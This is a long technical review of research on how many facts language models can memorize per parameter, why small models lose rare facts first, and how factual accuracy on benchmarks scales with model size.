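Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. They used random facts and looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them without a single error. Each fact could have up to 40,000 exposures, and an automated search tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. They did this for 11 data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, and the logarithmic curve that best fitted the smallest width d was

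d ≈ 2.76 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1.

A statistical test rejected a power law, in which the width would grow in proportion to a fixed power of N, the number of facts. When N rose 32-fold, from 1,560 to 49,920, the smallest width rose only from about 10 to 19. If the number of parameters grew linearly with N, the width should have grown more than fivefold, because with a fixed vocabulary the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width.

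The embedding table, which has a row of d numbers for each entity, accounts for the difference. Each entity is the subject of three facts. The largest data set has 16,640 entities, so naming one takes 14 bits, and an entity's three facts take 42 bits. Its row has 19 numbers, which gives 2.2 bits per number. Adding facts means adding entities, and therefore rows. The number of rows grows in proportion to N and the length of each row in proportion to log N, so the table grows as N log N. The bits in the facts also grow as N log N, because each fact takes more bits when there are more possible answers. The logarithmic law for the width and the constant number of bits per parameter therefore describe the same measurements.

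Another of their experiments shows what happens when the table has to shrink. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but spread them over fewer entities and more relations. Combining the widths they report with their formula for the number of parameters gives the following:

| Entities × relations | Smallest width | Parameters in the table | Other parameters | Bits in the facts | Bits per parameter |
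|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 × 1 | 6 | 55,302 | 522 | 121,400 | 2.2 |
| 576 × 16 | 38 | 22,496 | 17,898 | 84,500 | 2.1 |
| 96 × 96 | 45 | 8,640 | 24,975 | 60,700 | 1.8 |

In the last row, three quarters of the parameters are in the attention and feed-forward parts. The width is more than seven times that in the first row, but the ratio is only slightly lower. Ordinary language models, which spell most names with several shared tokens, are more like the model in the last row than the one in the first.

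The number of bits stored per parameter is also close to 2 at both one layer and sixteen. At a width of 8, the one-layer model could memorize about 730 facts and the sixteen-layer model about 4,850, so capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers. But most of the one-layer model's parameters are in its table, so the sixteen-layer model has only about 9.4 times as many parameters. The bits in the memorized facts grew about 8.9 times.

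The extra training did not raise the ratio for GPT-2, even with 40 times as many exposures as in the biography experiments. Reaching that ratio did depend on tuning, however. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the number of parameters outside the table grew about as N^1.5, which is worse than linear. Only with the full search did facts that hold in both directions (if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A) need a smaller width than unrelated facts, so the models of Lu and colleagues may have stored redundant facts twice because of how they were trained.

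Two bits per parameter is probably not a universal limit. Basareh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the newer OLMo-3 design, which memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. Even if the OLMo-3 model has separate tables for reading and producing tokens, it stored about 2.7 bits per parameter, more than any model achieved on the biographies. These networks are tiny, and nobody has shown that the advantage lasts at the scale of a usable language model.

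### What a 7-billion-parameter model ought to know

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion.

That belief implies a density of less than 0.7 bits per word, which they did not measure. Their own biographies are somewhat denser. Anya Forger's, for example, has 47.6 bits of attributes in 54 words, or nearly 0.9 bits per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would hold about 18 billion bits, too many for the model. Wikipedia alone would hold about 4 billion, which would fit even at 1 bit per parameter.

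Real models of this size know far less. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025) tested Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The model answered 7.3 percent correctly. It did no better on the 3,449 questions with a source in Wikipedia, which every major developer uses for training.

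More training on the same facts helped a lot. Lin and colleagues had a model write study material on six million Wikipedia articles, a trillion tokens of paraphrases, questions and other exercises. They then continued training the 8-billion-parameter model on this material mixed with ordinary text. Its SimpleQA score rose to 23.5 percent, above that of the original Llama model with 405 billion parameters. When they used only the articles behind the Wikipedia questions, about 0.1 percent of the encyclopedia, the score on those questions reached 66 percent. This is weak evidence about whether all of Wikipedia would fit, because the model had a thousandth as much to learn and its score dropped in the same setup when they added other articles. The first result is better evidence that the original training left room unused, or used it for something else.

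Some of the missing facts may be in the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could complete 95 to 98 percent of a set of Wikipedia facts when given the original passage, but failed to answer questions about 25 to 33 percent of the facts unless they could reason first. Small models may also use much of their capacity on low-value text, which the biography models were not trained on. The biography models reached 2 bits per parameter only after 1,000 differently worded exposures to each person, and most facts on the web appear far fewer times.

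## Why small models lose rare facts first

Web pages contain product serial numbers, boilerplate and other text of no lasting interest along with the facts that people later ask about. As a result, a model trained on them stores fewer useful facts than its parameters could hold, and the missing ones are mostly rare.

### Useful facts among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much low-value text reduces a model's capacity to store useful facts. They trained on biographies of two sets of invented people. One eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of the people whose facts they would later count, and the other seven eighths, the junk, came from biographies of 100 million other people. A run with 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures each has 20 million useful biographies and about 140 million junk ones, so each junk person appears fewer than two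 times on average. That is too seldom for the model to learn much about any of them, so facts about junk people did not simply fill the parameters. The junk still reduced the capacity for useful facts about 20-fold.

The table compares each run with a model trained at 100 exposures and no junk, which stored a little over 1 bit per parameter.

| Exposures per useful fact | Other text | Length of training | Capacity for useful facts |
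|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | Junk about 100 million people | 8 | 5% |
| 300 | Junk about 100 million people | 24 | 33% |
| 600 | Junk about 100 million people | 48 | 67% |
| 1,000 | Junk about 100 million people | 80 | 77% |
| 100 | Same junk, useful text tagged | 8 | 50% |
| 300 | Same junk, useful text tagged | 24 | 100% |
| 100 | Junk about only 1,000 people | 8 | 100% |

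More exposures recover much of the lost capacity, but less than it first appears from the table. A model with 1,000 exposures and no junk stores about 2 bits per parameter, so junk still reduces capacity by roughly 60 percent with that many exposures.

The last row shows that the amount of other text does not explain the harm. Junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over took up just as many tokens but did no harm. The web equivalent would be the millions of pages stating that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Such text wastes computing time but does not seem to displace other facts.

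### Source tags

The tagged rows come from runs in which every useful biography began with the same special token. Useful and junk biographies look alike, so without the token a model cannot predict which people will come up again. Adding the token shrank the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. The training procedure did not label the token as a sign of quality, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can learn on their own which sources are useful. They suggest putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of every web page.

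Later experiments tried this in ordinary pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the domain name before each document for the first 90 percent of training and leaves it out for the last 10 percent, because models trained only on tagged text do worse when the tag is missing. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as one trained without them did after 100 billion. Labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference there. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), such labels helped once they were fine-grained, but combining them with web addresses gave no further improvement.

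These savings are useful but much smaller than the tenfold improvement on the biographies. They also come from general benchmarks (an average over nine tasks in the comparison of 60 and 100 billion tokens), which do not measure how many facts a model stores. Tags can do harm too. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, found that tagged models were worse at inferring the type of text from a short passage, which lowered their scores on some tasks.

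### Which features a small model keeps

Everything in the training text competes to change the same parameters, and junk is an extreme case of this problem. Rare facts compete badly because, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the updates that reinforce them are infrequent and erratic.

*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) showed that BERT learned frequent facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy was about 0.8 on facts that appeared 100 times in training and close to zero on those that appeared fewer than 15 times. Another test mixed facts that followed a general pattern with exceptions to it. When every fact appeared once, BERT learned all the regular facts and about 80 percent of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, BERT learned all the exceptions, but they displaced some of the regular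 facts, and accuracy on those dropped to about 90 percent.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a rule for who wins this competition in a simplified network. The network has to perform several tasks, and in each of them it predicts some numbers from an input of 1,024 numbers. Before predicting anything, it must compress the input into N numbers, where N is its width. Each task depends on a set of features, meaning directions in the input that carry information about the answer, and some features matter more than others. If task k makes up a share π of the examples, and its j-th feature has strength λ, then the utility of that feature is

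u = π × λ.

Huang and colleagues proved that the network with the lowest total loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to, and loses the rest.

Take two tasks, a common one that makes up 95 percent of the examples and a rare one that makes up 5 percent. In both, the first feature has strength 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on, falling as 1/j². The utilities then rank as follows:

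| Rank | Feature | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 uses its whole width for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network of width 5 also learns the rare task's first feature, which accounts for 61 percent of that task. The width-4 network could have learned this feature in place of the common task's fourth feature, a minor refinement, but training minimizes the total loss, and the swap would have raised it by 0.009.

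The required width grows more slowly than the task's rarity. If the rare task made up 0.05 percent of the examples instead of 5 percent, 44 features of the common task would rank ahead of it, and the network would need a width of 45. A task 100 times rarer therefore needs about nine times the width, although the multiple depends on how fast the strengths fall.

To check the rule, Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks with unequal frequencies. The loss on each task was close to the prediction, and training ten times longer did not improve the loss. In the version most like a list of facts, each task had a single feature of equal strength, so only frequency could determine which tasks a network learned. The rule predicts that a network of width N learns only the N most common tasks, and the trained networks did almost exactly that. This is the simplest form of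 the frequency cutoff that Li describes for facts in real models. The rarest task, which made up about 0.06 percent of the examples, needed a width of 32 even though it was no harder than the rest.

When features differ in strength, frequency alone does not determine which ones a model learns. A strong feature of a rare task can take priority over the minor features of a common task, as it did in some of the 32-task runs. Lu and colleagues found something similar with a table of Chinese companies. When a model learned two attributes together, the one that was harder to memorize took up more than its share of the model's capacity, compared with two half-size models that each learned one attribute. This may be because a fact the model cannot guess at all adds more to the loss than one it can half guess from the company's name, so storing it reduces the loss more. Lu and colleagues also varied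 the frequency of two attributes and found that the more frequent one crowded out the other.

Keeping the best N features uses the width efficiently, but training on facts may not use a model's capacity that well. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that a model answers fewer questions correctly than its capacity allows whenever the facts in its training text contain more information than it can hold, and that a skewed frequency distribution makes the shortfall worse. For an extreme example of how this could happen, suppose a model has room for 1,000 founding years at 9 bits each, and its training text contains 2,000. If it gives every year 4.5 bits, it narrows each one down to about 22 candidates out of 500, so it fills its capacity but still gets most of the answers wrong.

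Ye and colleagues used the training loss to choose which text to leave out, so that the model saw fewer facts at more even frequencies. Trained this way on an annotated Wikipedia corpus, a GPT-2 model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full corpus. This is hard to explain by size alone, since selecting better text helped as much as having ten times the parameters. It also suggests that the larger model used only a small part of its capacity. But the method works by leaving some facts out of training, so it suits a model with a known purpose better than one that has to answer questions about anything.

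### Learned, then overwritten

The utility rule describes the outcome of training, but it doesn't explain how a model of any size learns something that appears once in several hundred steps, when every step in between changes the same parameters to fit other data. Huang and colleagues argue that small models learn rare items but soon lose them.

Their simplest example has one neuron and two tasks. The neuron can point in the direction the common task needs, in the direction the rare task needs, or somewhere in between. Let θ be its angle away from the common direction. An example of the rare task increases θ a little, and each example of the common task pulls it back. For small angles, what remains after G common examples is

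θ_G ≈ θ₀ e^(−2ηG),

where η is the size of a training step. With η = 0.01, 82 percent of the rare update survives ten common examples, 14 percent survives 100, and practically nothing survives 1,000. A rarer task has longer gaps, so each new example finds less of the last one to build on. A second neuron removes the problem, because each task can then have its own.

The pull of common tasks weakens in a larger network for another reason too. A task changes the parameters only as long as the network still makes errors on it, and Huang and colleagues put a limit on the combined pull of the common tasks:

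pull ≤ 2 √(λ₁ δ).

Here λ₁ is the highest utility among the common features, and δ is the common tasks' remaining error, weighted by their frequency. In the two-task example, a network that used a width of 4 for the common task would have δ = 0.21, and the limit would be 0.89. With a width of 40, δ would be 0.023 and the limit 0.30. Once a network is wide enough to do the common tasks well, they have little effect on the rest of it.

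This would also explain the results with junk text, although Allen-Zhu and Li did not test the mechanism. A biography of someone who appears only once always causes a large error, which leads to a large update that doesn't help the model with later text. Repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people stop causing errors once the model knows them.

A rare task usually has both fewer examples and longer gaps between them. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a set number of steps and then put all the missed examples into a single batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. For a task making up 0.06 percent of the examples, the longest gap of 1,280 steps put about 400 rare examples in a batch of 512. They tested gaps from 64 to 1,280 steps and widths from 32 to 256. In the narrow networks, the signal for the rare task jumped after each of these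 batches and fell back to almost nothing before the next one. The wide networks kept part of each gain and built on it until they had learned the task. Longer gaps hurt learning at every width, but far more in the narrow networks.

Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest network that memorizes every fact. In one version of the search, the frequencies of the facts followed Zipf's law, but every batch contained every fact at least once, so there were no gaps between a fact's appearances. The required width grew with the number of facts in much the same way as it did when all facts were equally common. Uneven frequency alone therefore does not seem to require a larger network. The experiment does not show which facts a network drops when it is too small, since the search accepted only networks that memorized them all. But it suggests that the training process, rather than a limit on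 what the weights can represent, is a main cause of the loss of rare facts.

Lu and colleagues tested overwriting in the extreme case, where a model never sees the earlier facts again. They trained a model on one set of facts until it had memorized as many as it could, then trained it on another set and tested it on both. A model that had learned 20.9 percent of a set of company longitudes could recall none of them after training on book authors. It also learned only 13.1 percent of the book authors, compared with 76.1 percent for a model trained on those alone. When both sets were attributes of companies, the loss on the later facts was much smaller (32.6 percent learned, compared with 38.9 percent alone), but recall of the earlier ones still fell to zero. Pretraining mixes its text, so its losses are less complete. Lu and colleagues suggest that a milder version affects rare facts that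 happen to appear only early in training.

### Tests on language models of five sizes

Regression tasks in a small linear network are very different from learning from text, so Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on language models, using the openly published OLMo pretraining software. They trained five models, labeled 4M to 4B, that actually have 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters. Each trained on up to 210 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, over about 50,000 steps.

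The researchers inserted into this text examples of a task that it could not already contain. They picked 100 random words and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example contained two of these words and a third word showing whether the first had the lower number. A second task asked for the word whose number was the sum of the other two, modulo 100. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. The models saw only half of them in training, so the other half could test whether a model had worked out the hidden numbers or only memorized pairs. The examples appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

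The larger models learned the tasks from much less frequent examples than the smaller ones. They also got unseen examples right, so they had learned the system behind the words. On the addition task, only larger models trained on frequent examples got unseen examples right. Huang and colleagues also tested spacing by inserting one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. The total number of examples stayed the same, but longer gaps led to higher loss on the task.

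They then examined the updates to the neurons in the first feed-forward layer that mattered most for the comparison task. For each batch, they measured the similarity between the direction of the actual update and the direction that would have improved the task, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. In the 1-billion model, the similarity was about 0.08 when a batch contained examples of the task and almost exactly zero for ordinary text (0.00008, with a spread of 0.02), so ordinary text neither helped nor disturbed the task. In the 20-million model, ordinary text alone had an average similarity of 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so it kept pushing the neurons along the direction the task depended on, and the similarity varied widely from batch to batch.

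A few hundred steps is a realistic gap for a rare fact. In a run of 50,000 steps, a fact that appears 100 times comes up about once every 500 steps, and one that appears ten times comes up once every 5,000. However, both tasks that Huang and colleagues inserted are rules that a model can work out from many examples, not isolated facts, such as a founding year, that it has to memorize. Their results show that ordinary text disturbs rare material more in small models. The same seems likely to hold for facts, but the evidence on facts comes from other experiments, such as those with biographies and company records. They also did not test models larger than 4.7 billion parameters or models trained on far more text than their size calls for, as many small models now are.

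### Whether unlimited text would close the gap

If interference only slows small models down, enough training should let them catch up. The biography models partly did so, going from 5 to 77 percent of the reference capacity as exposures rose from 100 to 1,000. Huang and colleagues argue that a gap would remain even with unlimited text, and they base this on the formula that researchers commonly fit to the loss of language models:

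L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is now the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, L₀ the loss that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. Huang and colleagues use α ≈ 0.46 and β ≈ 0.51. With unlimited text the last term disappears, and the avoidable loss, L − L₀, falls as N^(−0.46). For compute-optimal training, in which a developer chooses N and D to minimize loss for a fixed amount of computing, Huang and colleagues give N^(−0.34).

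On these figures, a model with ten times the parameters has 35 percent of the smaller model's avoidable loss if both have unlimited text, and 46 percent if both train compute-optimally. A small model might still match a somewhat larger one by training much longer, if the larger one has had limited text. But when the difference in size is large enough, the smaller model does worse even with unlimited text than the larger one does with an ordinary amount. Huang and colleagues attribute this remaining difference in loss to parameters alone.

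The two exponents do not fit together, though. If computing cost is proportional to N × D, then minimizing the formula's loss for a fixed cost makes the text term equal to α/β times the size term. The avoidable loss is then

(1 + α/β) × A/N^α ≈ 1.9 × A/N^0.46,

which falls with the same exponent as in the case of unlimited text. The argument survives the correction. With these exponents, a model with unlimited text matches a compute-optimal model about four times its size, because 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9, and it cannot match a larger one. The factor of four depends heavily on the exponents. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published smaller ones for the same formula, 0.34 and 0.28, which would raise it to about ten.

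The more serious weakness is that the argument assumes the formula holds with unlimited text, though researchers fitted it to training runs of limited length. If the size term behaved differently after a thousand times more training, the gap between small and large models could narrow or widen. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law need not hold in the limit, and they use the argument to motivate their experiments. The formula also predicts average loss over all text, so even a lasting gap in loss need not reflect missing facts.

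The simplified network supports the conclusion more directly, because its width sets a firm limit and longer training does not help. Whether real models behave the same way depends on whether they are full, meaning they have already stored all they can. The biography models gained from more exposures because the useful facts fit and the junk only interfered. A full model can gain from repetition only by giving up something else.

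### Teaching a full model something new

If pretraining uses up a small model's capacity, training it on anything new afterwards should make it forget part of what it knows. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models* by pretraining small models on English and then training them on Spanish, which competes for the same parameters, as any new material would.

One experiment used two versions of a model with 6 million parameters. One version had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the compute-optimal amount, and the other on 17,000 per parameter, a total of 100 billion tokens. Both were then trained on Spanish text, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English text. The briefly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. The other could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing the strength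 of the penalty only traded performance in one language for performance in the other. When the penalty was strong, models that were small or had trained for a long time often failed to reach the target for Spanish, even after 100 passes through the text.

Marek and colleagues found that model size and pretraining length affected forgetting separately. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more. When they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Some small commercial models, such as Liquid AI's, have trained for even longer in proportion to their size. However, a ratio of training to size that uses up the capacity of a 6-million-parameter model may not do so for one 200 times larger, because a larger training set repeats the same text less often.

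Much forgetting has causes other than limited capacity. A model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks in sequence, including addition and sorting digits, and forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It kept all four when its training also included examples of the earlier tasks that an earlier copy of the model had generated. This technique, called replay, made more difference than size did in a wider comparison of models trained on educational web pages and then on mathematics. It also worked for Llama 3.2 1B, a finished chat model that Marek and colleagues trained to write code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, also reduced forgetting but required many more steps.

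A developer can therefore prevent much of the forgetting in a small model, but only while the model has spare capacity. The evidence for that limit comes from models of up to 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues estimated how full a model was from its size and loss, without measuring the information in it. They also did not check individual facts, so a higher loss on English text could mean either that a model had lost dates and names or that its English had become less fluent.

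## How accuracy on factual questions changes with model size

Measurements since 2020 show that small models answer fewer closed-book questions correctly than large models and do worst on obscure subjects. These results support the view that small models hold fewer facts and lose the rare ones first. Accuracy rises slowly with model size. In several families of open models, making a model ten times larger raises its score by 20 to 26 percentage points, and the gap between small and large models depends heavily on which facts the test covers.

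### Early measurements

The first systematic test was *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, from 2020. It used versions of Google's T5 model with up to about 11 billion parameters, ten times more than earlier work on the question had considered. The researchers fine-tuned the models on closed-book questions and answers. Larger models did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

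Two papers from 2022 examined how the frequency of facts affects accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues linked accuracy to the number of related pretraining documents, meaning those that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), a paper on reasoning about obscure subjects, they found causal as well as correlational evidence for the effect of document counts. Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that a model's own memory is reliable only for popular subjects, and that it needs retrieved documents for the rest. Average performance has improved over several generations of larger models, but the 2026 survey *Long-Tail Knowledge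 in Large Language Models* still describes failures on rare and specialized knowledge.

### One family at a time

The cleanest comparisons use models that differ in size and little else. The Pythia suite from the research group EleutherAI comes close, because all its models were trained on 300 billion tokens. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested seven Pythia models and 24 others from the GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. Of the 31 models, 19 had only been pretrained and 12 had also received further training.

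The study mainly tested how models respond when a prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London". To interpret the results, the researchers also measured what each model could recall without a false statement in the prompt. They gave every model 2,146 unfinished statements, such as "The capital of Hungary is", and counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared in the next ten tokens.

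The table shows their results for two model families, and results for SmolLM models from a separate experiment on a different set of facts. The last column gives the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 13% (160 million) | 53% (12 billion) | 21 points |
| Qwen3, pretrained only | 28% (0.6 billion) | 64% (14 billion) | 26 points |
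| SmolLM | 12.5% (135 million) | 34.7% (1.7 billion) | 20 points |

Accuracy varies widely by kind of fact. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly completed 85 percent or more of the statements about capitals and official languages. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and all the GPT-2 models failed to name a single book's author. Capitals and languages make up 411 of the 2,146 statements, so a model that got 85 percent of them right and everything else wrong would score 16 percent overall. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters can gain at most 3 more points from these statements, so almost all further gains must come from athletes' sports, authors, company founders and company headquarters.

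The SmolLM figures come from *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026). As a control, the paper also reports results for the same designs trained on anonymized text, from which the models could learn the language but few facts about named things. On the same test, LAMA, these models scored 0.7 percent at 135 million parameters and 3.9 percent at 1.7 billion. Nearly all of the gain in the table therefore depends on facts in the training text, rather than on larger models being better at using language or guessing.

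*NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar result for the nanochat models, a family with public training data. Closed-book accuracy rose with size on two question sets, and models of every size did better on questions whose answers appeared in their training text. When the researchers gave the models a passage from that text containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply at every size, with generally greater relative improvement for the smaller models. The smaller models could use a fact when the passage supplied it, so misunderstanding the question does not explain most of their failures.

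### Why comparisons across families mislead

A smaller model from one developer can score higher on factual questions than a larger one from another. In tests by Smith and colleagues, who asked models to list scholarly papers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen3 8B, with the same number of parameters, scored 0.05. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, scored 0.36. Comparing models from different developers can therefore hide the effect of size on accuracy.

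Differences in training data are one reason. Fouilhé and colleagues list 300 billion training tokens for each Pythia model, 1 to 3 trillion for Ministral 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. But the amount of text doesn't fully explain the differences. Their best Ministral 3 base model, which has at most 14 billion parameters, recalled 78 percent of the facts. A Qwen3 model of that size recalled 64 percent, despite training on at least 12 times as much text. Which documents a developer includes, how often it repeats them and what it does after pretraining could all matter.

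Comparing models within one family does not fully isolate the effect of size. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 and 0.45 on scholarly papers. The question format can also favor some models. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all 31 models the same unfinished statements and allowed only ten tokens for an answer, too few for models trained to reason before answering to do so. They acknowledge this limitation, which is a good reason to rely on their pretrained-only models when looking for the effect of size.

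### Factual and reasoning gaps in the same models

DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash allow a direct comparison of facts and reasoning in two current models from one developer. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters. V4-Flash has 284 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, and Pro is 5.6 times larger by total parameters and about 3.8 times larger by active parameters.

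*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives both models' scores with reasoning switched off and with the longest reasoning. The selection below includes SimpleQA Verified (a revised version of SimpleQA) and its Chinese counterpart.

| Test | Flash, no reasoning | Pro, no reasoning | Pro's lead | Flash, longest reasoning | Pro, longest reasoning | Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
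| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 23.1 | 45.0 | 21.9 | 34.1 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 71.5 | 75.8 | 4.3 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 5.5 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 40.8 | 31.7 | −9.1 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 0.4 |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 33.0 | 38.3 | 5.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 55.2 | 56.8 | 1.6 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 49.1 | 59.1 | 10.0 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 11.0 |

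With reasoning, Flash's score on HMMT, a university-run mathematics contest, rises from 40.8 to 94.8, nearly matching Pro's. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning raises both models' scores by 11 to 13 points, and the gap between them stays as wide as before. DeepSeek's report attributes the difference on knowledge tests to Pro's larger parameter count, but it describes no experiment that separates the effect of size from that of other differences between the two models.

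Scores near 95 percent leave little room for a gap, so the HMMT result alone could exaggerate the contrast. Scores on Apex are lower, and Pro still leads by only 5.3 points. Pro leads by 11 points on the long computer tasks in Terminal-Bench, so size also helps with some work that doesn't test isolated facts. The gap varies among factual tests too. It is small on Chinese SimpleQA, where Flash already answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, perhaps because they cover subjects that are common in DeepSeek's training text. A larger model can gain little when the smaller one has already stored most of the answers.

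Multiple-choice tests can also understate the factual gap between smaller and larger models, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on medical questions. The larger model led by an average of 8.7 points with answer choices and 13.4 points without them. Some of the larger models were closed and of undisclosed size. Replacing two of them with open models of known size reduced the leads to 7.2 and 10.9 points. The comparison between formats is approximate because the one without choices used fewer questions.

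### Declining to answer

Tests of factual knowledge often report how frequently a model makes things up, which can be misleading about what it has stored. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a closed-book test covering subjects such as law, health and business. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 percent, the third lowest on the test. A model could reach a low rate by declining nearly everything, so the rate does not measure how many facts it has stored.

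Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, has the best accuracy, at 79 percent. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered 12 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 9 percent. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get fully right, is therefore about 57 percent. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not always more reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in its line, had a hallucination rate of 26 percent, compared with 48 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus.

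Accuracy is the better measure for studying the effect of model size, but it is also biased. It counts a declined question as a failure, so it can understate how much a model that often declines to answer has stored.

### A formula for recalling scholarly papers

Most studies vary either model size or how common the facts are, but Smith and colleagues combined the two in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "Climate change", with about 1.2 million papers in the OpenAlex database, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32 papers. Their main analysis uses the 16 dense models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

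An automated service called SourceVerify looked up each reference in databases and compared its details with the closest match. The title and the identifier each carry a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the venue 0.15 each. A detail earns 1 if it matches, less if it matches partly, 0 if the service cannot confirm it and −1 if the database contradicts it. The score ignores missing details and cannot fall below zero. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal and no identifier scores

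(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60.

A language model, Kimi K2, then scored the reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. The reference's quality is the product of the two scores.

The formula that best fitted the 384 combinations of model and topic was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

S is the number of papers on the topic in OpenAlex, a proxy for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising steeply in the middle and flattening at both ends.

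Smith and colleagues define P as the parameter count, but the formula only makes sense if P is in billions. With the full count of 8,000,000,000 for an 8-billion model, it would predict nearly perfect references even on the rarest topic. Using 8 instead gives the following:

| Model size | Climate change (S = 1.2 million) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (S = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | σ(1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19) = 0.26 | σ(1.34 + 0.69 − 5.19) = 0.04 |
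| 405 billion | σ(3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19) = 0.81 | σ(3.86 + 0.69 − 5.19) = 0.35 |

The two coefficients imply that if a topic is ten times rarer, a model needs 10^(0.46/1.48), or about two, times as many parameters to recall it equally well. Climate change has about 38,000 times as many papers as the rural dropout topic, so a model would need about 211 billion parameters to do as well on rural dropout as an 8-billion-parameter model does on climate change.

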